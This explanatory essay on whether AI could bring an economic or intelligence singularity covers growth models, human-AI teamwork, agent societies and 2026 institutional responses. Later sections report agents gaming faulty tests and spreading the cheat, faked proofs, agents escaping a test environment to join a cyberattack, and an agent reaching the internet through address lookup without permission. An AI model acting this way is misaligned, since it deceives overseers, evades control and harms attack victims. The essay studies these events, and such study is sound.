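In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), a first version of which circulated in 2015, Nordhaus looked for evidence that the economy was escaping this limit. His model also depends on the elasticity of substitution, but between information and conventional inputs such as labour.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, businesses use increasing amounts of information capital per worker. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Once labour hardly matters, output is roughly proportional to the amount of capital times its effectiveness. If people save a constant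 share of income, the growth rate then rises by about 10 per cent a year, for example from 20 per cent to 22 per cent. Even so, output would still be finite at every date.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as such a singularity approaches. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, goes through them and gives the overall conclusion that no singularity is likely before 2100.

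| Expected sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
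| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth was slowing down |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected. This is good evidence that computers had not set off an economic singularity by the late 2010s. It is weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because the data are older and because a new sector starts small, as Hanson's growth modes did, and so barely affects averages for the whole economy. If AI made up 1 per cent of the economy and doubled in a year, it would directly add only one percentage point to growth.

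Investment has since risen steeply. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it connected with AI. This spending should raise information's share of the capital stock, which is one of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity. But the companies are investing because they expect demand, which may not appear.

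Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is already making the economy more efficient. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. But over the year to that quarter it had grown by 1.9 per cent, close to the average since the Second World War. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect. Productivity growth would have to keep rising for years to count as a sign of a singularity, and slow adoption by businesses could delay that rise even if AI progress kept accelerating.

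### Ways past the ceiling

The scarce services may not stay scarce, because AI could learn them too. In the two-service economy, nursing limits growth only as long as it never improves. More generally, if a share of spending goes on work that machines can't improve and people won't replace with anything else, making everything else free multiplies output by one divided by that share. Output doubles if the share is a half, rises tenfold if it is a tenth, and rises a hundredfold if it is a hundredth. An economy that grew tenfold in ten years would grow by about 26 per cent a year. Such a ceiling rules out infinite growth but allows growth that most people would call an explosion.

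Some services may resist automation because people want a human to provide them. Recordings have made music almost free, yet people still pay to see four people play a quartet live, and a machine can't offer that however well it plays. But tastes can change. Some users missed GPT-4o as they might a friend, though companionship would once have seemed like something only people could offer. Nobody knows how large the share of strictly human services will be once machines can do most of the work well, and the ceiling on growth depends on that share.

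People may also develop new needs that only AI can meet. The task-artifact cycle makes this quite likely. Once AI agents write most of a company's code, the company may need other agents to check it, because there is too much for people to read. But new needs often create human work too. For example, the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found left a backlog of repairs. Meeting some of the new needs also only offsets new problems. A company that pays for AI to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks may end up no safer than before.

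New needs must also grow very fast for spending on AI to keep rising. If running costs keep falling fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues used, people will have to use four times as much AI each year just to keep spending level. ChatGPT use grew faster than that between June 2024 and June 2025, when its total daily messages rose almost sixfold. But it was still gaining many new users, and most of its users paid nothing. Over a tenth of the world's adults were already using it by then, so new users alone could not have sustained that growth for long. Each user would have to use far more AI, perhaps by running many agents all day. That is plausible for businesses, but much less so for someone who wants a recipe or some advice.

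AI research is the clearest case where progress might not depend on consumers' needs. A laboratory can train a system to write faster training code whether or not any consumer wants it. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI progress could therefore accelerate inside a laboratory while most of the economy hardly changed. The laboratory would still face bottlenecks, such as a limited supply of chips for experiments, but labor shortages in unrelated fields such as nursing would not slow it down.

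The laboratory still needs money, though, and that money comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. If people's spending moves towards services AI cannot provide, companies whose progress depends on buying ever more chips will slow down.

Once acceleration became self-sustaining, a laboratory could continue it without buying more each year, but would still have to pay for electricity, salaries and replacements for worn-out chips. It would need its customers or investors to keep paying roughly what they pay now, but it would not need its customers to want anything new.

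## One superintelligence or many humans and machines together

Even if a laboratory no longer needed its customers to want anything new, it might still need people to work alongside its machines. There would be little need for them if it had Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would outdo everyone at everything. Other theorists expect a growing population of people and machines whose intelligence depends largely on how they work together. If they are right, people could continue to shape progress by taking part in the work.

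### Groups that beat their members

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, named this idea "multiplicity" in 2015. In the World Economic Forum's *Will machines make better decisions than humans?*, he proposed replacing the singularity with multiplicity, in which diverse groups of people ask important questions and work with diverse groups of machines to answer them. Klotz's *How AI Can Amplify Human Competencies*, an interview with Goldberg, describes multiplicity as a partnership towards human goals.

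Goldberg's main reason comes from ensemble learning, the study of how several machines can decide better than one. Suppose several machines each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their answers are put to a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three machines and 92 per cent with eleven. If all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single machine.

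The benefit therefore depends on diversity, which adding people does not guarantee. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. Mathematically, a varied enough group of machines would get the same benefit without people, so Goldberg's case for including people rests on their role in asking the questions.

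*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) extends the idea to a whole society, whose members would include people, machines, and organisations that combine the two. Each member would have its own view of the world, and they would form temporary coalitions instead of obeying a fixed hierarchy. Veitas and Weinbaum think society's intelligence grows through a feedback loop as old as toolmaking. Farming, for example, let people settle, which created problems such as storing goods and managing waste. Solving these problems produced the knowledge to build larger settlements. Veitas and Weinbaum call this growth "intelligence expansion" instead of Good's "explosion", but the term covers sudden leaps as well as gradual growth, so it does not imply slower change.

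Veitas and Weinbaum see three possible futures: collapse, a forceful attempt to bring progress under control, and flourishing. They base their hope for flourishing on biological evolution, which tries many variations at once. A failed species does very little harm to life as a whole, while a successful one can pass on its advantages for millions of years. A society that runs many independent experiments might benefit from surprises in the same way, if failures stay local. They admit that dense connections make failures harder to contain, because a rumour or a computer virus can now spread worldwide before anyone can respond.

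They also expect technology to bring such abundance that nobody has to compete to survive. Hutter expects competition for survival to continue even in a world of software minds. They would quickly use up the available computing power, and those that sought more of it would multiply at the expense of the rest. This seems the safer assumption when anyone can copy a mind easily, because the number of copies can grow until they use all the available resources.

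### The next explosion as a social one

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue from history. The three belong to a research team at Google, and they call the picture of a single vast mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions and arises from interaction. Even "human-level" intelligence belongs more to societies than to individuals.
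2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy.
3. AI continues this sequence. Language models learn from the record of human social life, and reasoning models solve problems by a kind of internal debate.
4. The next leap will therefore come from societies of many minds, with billions of people working among hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions.
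5. People will remain part of these societies, in institutions where people and machines check one another.

Their example of an earlier leap is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts. He did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he served could manage more than any one person in it could. They expect AI agents to organise themselves in similar ways. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same.

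### Debates inside a single model

The claim about internal debate rests on experiments that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models that had not been trained to reason at length. They then used another AI model to count signs of conversation in what each model wrote while working toward its answer.

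The reasoning models wrote much more like people arguing. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. These figures are adjusted for the greater length of R1's reasoning. When the task was to rewrite a sentence more creatively, the judging model identified seven distinct voices in the reasoning, including one that proposed alternatives and another that objected when an alternative changed the meaning. The judge was reasonably reliable on real debates with the speakers' names removed, attributing 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

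To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model while it was reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found one that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8 per cent.

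This shows that the feature affects reasoning, but not that debate does. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the gain of nearly 28 points therefore seems specific to surprise, which often comes just before someone notices a mistake. The altered model also checked its results about six more times per puzzle. In a statistical breakdown, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, but the rest need not come from conversation either.

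The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for giving correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and it increasingly questioned and contradicted itself without being rewarded for it. Before this reward training, they trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue version of Qwen scored 38 per cent and the monologue version 28. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. Qwen without this prior training eventually caught up with the dialogue version. Dialogue thus helps small models learn simple tasks faster, but whether it raises the limit of what large models can do is unknown.

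Even if internal debate is as important as Kim and colleagues think, it doesn't favour many minds over one, because all the voices belong to a single model, which one company can train and run. Good's machine could contain such a society and work without anyone else. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group of people or a single mind that is itself simulating a group, but the answer doesn't affect whether people will be included.

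### What earlier leaps can predict

The other parts of the argument have similar gaps. Intelligence surely has many dimensions, but one system can still be ahead on most of them, as people are ahead of dogs. Hutter combines them into a single number by averaging how well an agent achieves its goals across every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate this number exactly, but it shows that an overall ranking is possible even when intelligence has many dimensions.

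Social organisation and better brains probably developed together, although Evans and colleagues write that no earlier leap was an upgrade to individual minds. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and no group of chimpanzees has developed writing. More importantly, people were part of every leap since language because nothing else could do the thinking, so we can't infer from that history what will happen once something else can.

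A social leap can also be fast. The process in Kremer's model is entirely social, yet it leads to infinite growth at a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues include large groups of cooperating agents among their routes to superintelligence. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the intelligence explosion "is already here". They disagree with Good more about what will explode than about whether an explosion will happen.

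Hutter is more cautious about groups. A larger society should produce more inventions per year, but its decisions do not clearly improve as more individuals take part. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but nobody knows whether colonies keep getting more intelligent as they grow. Whether a society of agents accelerates would depend on how much each addition helps to produce the next, as it does for a single laboratory.

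The claim that people will remain is the weakest part of the argument, because nothing earlier supports it. Evans and colleagues propose, rather than predict, institutions in which people would have a role. With a trillion agents, people would make up less than 1 per cent of the combined population. A small minority can still govern, but it needs a source of power that the majority can't do without.

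### Fast from outside, ordinary from inside

Speed makes it harder for people to keep such a role. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computation rapidly gets faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become able to do things they could not do before at any speed. If a society of software minds lived in a simulated world and someone doubled its speed, the inhabitants would notice no change inside it, because their clocks and conversations would speed up with their thoughts. If they could see out, the people outside would seem to have slowed down. If the simulation's speed followed a curve that reached infinity at a fixed date, the inhabitants could live through an endless future before that date and find each day ordinary.

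If the new computing power instead goes into adding more minds without making any of them cleverer, none of them experiences an intelligence explosion, even if the society as a whole becomes far more capable. The society that Evans and colleagues describe could change this way, and each participant would see only a busier version of ordinary life.

People outside the machine society would see events speed up until they could no longer follow them. They might record events and study them in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Hutter adds that efficiently compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who lacks the key, so an advanced machine society might not look intelligent to us. This gives the idea of a horizon of prediction a precise form, in which two groups could disagree about whether a singularity had happened while both correctly described their own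 experience.

In a mixed society, people would be the slow members. To agents that think 50 times as fast as a person, an hour's wait for approval would feel like two days, and a week's wait for a committee's reply would feel like nearly a year. As agents become faster, waiting for people holds them back more, and a company with competitors would be tempted to stop consulting people. Hutter expects people to play a diminishing part for this reason. Connecting brains to computers would help only for a while, because only the artificial part could keep growing. Real agents have less of a speed advantage than Hutter's simulated minds, since they often have to wait for experiments and other events that happen at normal speed.

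### People and computers at chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer, and drew a match against Veselin Topalov. Players later called such partnerships "centaurs".

For some years human-computer teams did well at chess, even without great players. In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398, about the level of ordinary club players, so their skill presumably lay in using the machines.

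That result compares teams with other teams, while *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares them with computers playing alone. Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by unaided computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Even in their best years, the partnerships therefore had an advantage on at most one of the two measures.

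By 2017 a computer program had won a major freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, few games now have a winner. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of games in the final of the 28th world championship were draws. The champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, won four games and drew twelve, and said that success depends on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". The share of draws was similar in the 32nd championship, at 119 of 136 games, according to a summary on Slashdot.

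Jon Edwards, who won that 32nd championship, calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine" in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. If computers make its players irrelevant, Edwards expects other fields to follow. The high share of draws is consistent with players becoming irrelevant, though it may partly reflect chess itself, in which neither side can win if both defend well enough. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so nobody has to decide what counts as success, which is a large part of the work in research and politics. Correspondence chess is therefore better evidence about calculation and the choice of moves than about the choice of goals.

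### When people add something and when they get in the way

Hundreds of experiments have now tested people working with AI outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents carried out a new review that covered only generative AI and hardly overlapped with the first. The table gives the average advantage of people working with AI, in standard deviations.

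| Compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An advantage of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the typical experiment that also tested AI alone, leaving the task to whichever of the person and the AI did better would have beaten combining them. The apparent worsening from −0.23 to −0.35 is within the margin of error. Comparing the combination with the better of the two also slightly understates how well it does, because picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards tends to pick one raised by luck.

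In the 2024 review, the result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI improved on people's performance alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a group of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69. People who know a subject can probably tell when to overrule the AI, while people who don't will overrule it at the wrong times.

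If this pattern holds, people will start to hinder rather than help on one task after another as AI overtakes them. That would be a serious problem for the idea of a lasting partnership, but most of the experiments test a single arrangement. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, but that finding is exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

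People may also need time to learn when to trust a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier data and found that partnerships tended to do better when people learned whether their answers had been right. When the AI also gave explanations, partnerships with this feedback tended to outperform either side alone, while those without it tended to do worse. Most studies gave people little chance to learn, so their results may understate what experienced partnerships can do. But the later history of centaur chess suggests that feedback helps only while people still have something to add.

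Researchers also chose the task and defined the score before each of these experiments began, so the experiments cannot measure what people contribute by deciding which problem is worth solving, which is the role Goldberg gave to people.

### Whether agents correct one another

The less people can check, the more a society of humans and machines depends on the machines to catch one another's errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

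When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw the rejected code, which still showed how to pass the test, cheated anyway.

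Honest agents could limit the spread if they spoke up early. When the record did not label a cheat as accepted or rejected, a warning in the team's chat kept cheating to 20 per cent. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, the same warning left cheating at 82 per cent. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. This supports Evans and colleagues' view that disagreement is useful and that designers should build it in.

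Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to cheat in every round and 64 planted to be honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On a second problem no agent cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

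These groups were large but not diverse, since about four-fifths of all the agents, including every agent in the large networks, ran on the same OpenAI model. Other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A network of different models might therefore resist the spread of cheating better, as Goldberg's argument would predict. But one model's good record may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

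Similar behaviour has appeared in less controlled settings. For example, agents at the simulated mathematics conference copied a trick for faking solutions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* traces the spread of fraudulent proofs to a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every accepted proof. According to Vaid, agents that reported such a cheat could not stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. There is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report it.

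Veitas and Weinbaum hoped that a varied society would spread its successes and contain its failures, as evolution does. Vaid's agents spread whatever the automatic check marked as a success, and the check was wrong. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Agents could run both safeguards, but somebody has to set them up and decide what the hidden tests should measure.

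## How far institutions set the pace and direction

Institutions make most decisions of that kind: the companies that run the agents, and the legislatures, courts and customers that constrain them. Technological determinists doubt that such decisions matter much, because they think technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology determines social change, from a weak form, which accepts that society influences technology but still treats technical momentum as the main influence. The rival view, the social shaping of technology, holds that people's interests, rules and beliefs help determine which technologies get built.

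### Which bicycle won

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, 1984) made the bicycle the standard example of social shaping. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to the hub of a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a bigger wheel went faster, and a 60-inch wheel carried its rider 4.8 metres per turn. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and showed off by risking a fall over the handlebars. Older men, and women in long skirts, considered the bicycle unsafe.

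These groups gave makers different problems to solve. For people who wanted safety, makers tried tricycles, smaller front wheels and eventually a chain to the rear wheel. With a chain, a 30-inch wheel that turns twice for each turn of the pedals goes as far as a 60-inch wheel that turns once. In 1888 John Dunlop introduced an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, mocked it until riders who used it began to win races. By the late 1890s the low "safety" bicycle had displaced the high one.

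The history of the bicycle is better evidence that society shapes how and when a technology develops than that it determines the eventual outcome. Nobody could have named the best bicycle in 1880, because people disagreed about what a bicycle was for. But once one design was both safer and faster, hardly anyone had a reason to prefer another, and it is hard to imagine the high-wheeled bicycle surviving in any society that had chains and air-filled tyres.

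Railway gauges are a better example of a choice that lasted. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled what Jedlička calls a "gauge war" in favour of the narrower track. Broad-gauge trains had done better in the official speed trials, but the narrow gauge already had several times as much track. Jedlička expects early choices about training data, open or closed models, and built-in instructions to have similarly lasting effects on AI. That seems less certain, because a company can retrain a model far more cheaply than a country can re-lay its railways. Lock-in is more likely in laws, chip supply and customers' habits.

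### When rivals leave no choice

Vinge's argument about competition is a good reply to the bicycle study. It holds even if technology has no logic of its own, as long as rivals will take any profitable step that others refuse. The more rivals there are, the less likely they are all to refuse. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of declining a step, the chance that all decline is 73 per cent with three rivals, 35 per cent with ten, and 4 per cent with thirty.

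People have nevertheless left some tempting steps untaken. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Many countries forbid human cloning, and they lose little by doing so because a cloned person would give an army or company little advantage. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, however, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

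Competition overrides choice when a step brings a large advantage, several actors can take it soon, and none can check that the others are holding back. AI clearly offers a large advantage. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, but Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI as Normal Technology* that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. Even controlling uranium has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military force.

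Advanced chips are partly comparable to uranium. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, present the case for restricting their sale. Part of that case is that China has spent more than $200 billion since 2014 trying to build its own chip industry. But an inspector can count chips and still not easily tell what they are computing, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that export controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

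Even under strong competition, a leading company has some freedom to slow down. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can stop for nearly six months before the rival catches up. A longer stop requires an agreement that the other companies can verify, or a government that can enforce one.

### Belief in an inevitable future

Fisher and Severini argue that people who call AI's course inevitable rely less on technical knowledge than on a view of history. These forecasters have to assume that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run trends are a sound basis for prediction, and that innovations will outpace bottlenecks. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's grand theory, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Sceptics' forecasts can also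 be wrong. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of people, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online.

They also think that believing human-level AI is inevitable helps make it so. A government or company that is sure someone will build it will race to be first, and if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This explains much of how governments talk, but a company no longer needs the belief to race. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Even a company that expected AI to level off in two years would want a better model to sell before then.

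Jedlička also criticises forecasts in which people lose control of the economy, culture and the state gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. The two main examples, both from 2025, are by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse. People in them hardly organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and every country follows much the same path, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently.

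The scenarios also leave out what people think is happening, which can matter as much as what is happening. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. The social change could come first and even prevent the technological singularity.

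For Fisher and Severini, expecting a singularity speeds AI up, while for Jedlička it may slow AI down. Both can be right, because the effect depends on who holds the expectation. Executives and generals are likely to race, while workers who expect to lose their jobs are likely to resist. Workers have often resisted new technology but have succeeded less often. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI, but those rules do not cover how it is developed. Jedlička describes more possible futures but does not try to predict which mechanism will prevail or when.

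### Three speeds

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan explain more specifically how institutions slow technology down. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They separate invention, application and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is application, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

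Invention can move fast because a laboratory needs only researchers, data and chips, and can test a model on benchmarks immediately. Application is slower, largely because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step job without error only 67 per cent of the time. Good results in development may also fail to carry over to real use. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a tool that hundreds of hospitals used and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

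Diffusion is usually the slowest stage, because organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and insurers have to decide what to allow. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David showed that electricity took about four decades to substantially raise productivity in American factories. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and gained far more once they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

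In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the argument, stressing that slow diffusion explains AI's slow effect on jobs but does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They recommend spreading defences across society instead of relying on keeping the technology away from attackers. The same month, with three colleagues, they criticised Google's report that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, as the prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

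*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 follow-up, makes the rejection of determinism a core premise. It argues that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone, and that AI companions, for instance, surprised most observers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly replies that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. A second reply is that laboratories can use AI without waiting for the public to adopt it. Lee and Thompson write that the best models are used only inside companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help to build new AI. Each company invents the model, builds the tool and employs the users.

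Diffusion takes much less time inside an AI laboratory than across the economy. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about fifteen months, whereas factories took four decades to adopt electric power. "AI as Normal Technology" is therefore persuasive about jobs and the wider economy, but its argument applies much less to whether AI research will keep accelerating. The laboratories still need outside money, so they depend on what customers come to want.

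### What it took to stop in 2026

Events at OpenAI in the second half of 2026 tested institutional restraint. In July, thousands of the company's agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in late July OpenAI stopped training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced the pause on 18 August, says it covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, with no date set for resuming it.

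OpenAI also slowed work on one model, Astra, before its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities, and that its own rules required stronger safeguards before work continued at full speed. Astra was nevertheless on the market by 11 September.

The new controls failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September an agent without permission to use the internet found it could reach a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

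The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have lost about 7 per cent of a year's work. The permanent safeguards may slow progress as much. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. If that applied to all experiments on a fixed stock of chips, software progress would be about 8 per cent slower by Greenblatt's formula while the monitoring continued. That is an upper estimate, because OpenAI monitors only some of its computing.

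OpenAI paused even though its investors were disappointed with its growth and Anthropic was earning more. Competition did not prevent a pause, but it may help explain why both pauses were short. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since its agents had broken into government websites. Liu mentions that some online commenters suspect a safety pause could hide a disappointing training run, which outsiders would find hard to rule out.

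A joint slowdown would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rivals would join, though Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be difficult. That weekend Amodei and other AI executives called for the industry to slow down. Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) links the call to fears of AI escaping human control. The call resembles Jedlička's social singularity, since the executives were reacting partly to something they expected, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed actual security failures.

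The call has had little visible effect on releases. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". But by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also supports international standards for when development should slow or stop, but it could do so for years without being bound by any.

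Only governments could make a slowdown binding, and the United States has not done so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
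| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals is law, so they have changed nothing yet. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate.

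### Five tests for a rupture

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies or breaking from it.

| Test | Continuous path | Rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple scaling models still predict performance | They fail abruptly across many fields |
| Self-improvement | People oversee the work | Systems materially improve themselves without human oversight |
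| Governance | Audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data remain scarce | Synthetic data and abundant computing power remove the limits |
| Absorption | Jobs, education and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The forecasting test gives mixed results. More training computation still produces fairly predictable gains, but a straight line through Anthropic's scores up to October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the progress since then. The test is also flawed because a simple formula can predict well for decades even as its predictions approach infinity, as von Foerster's did.

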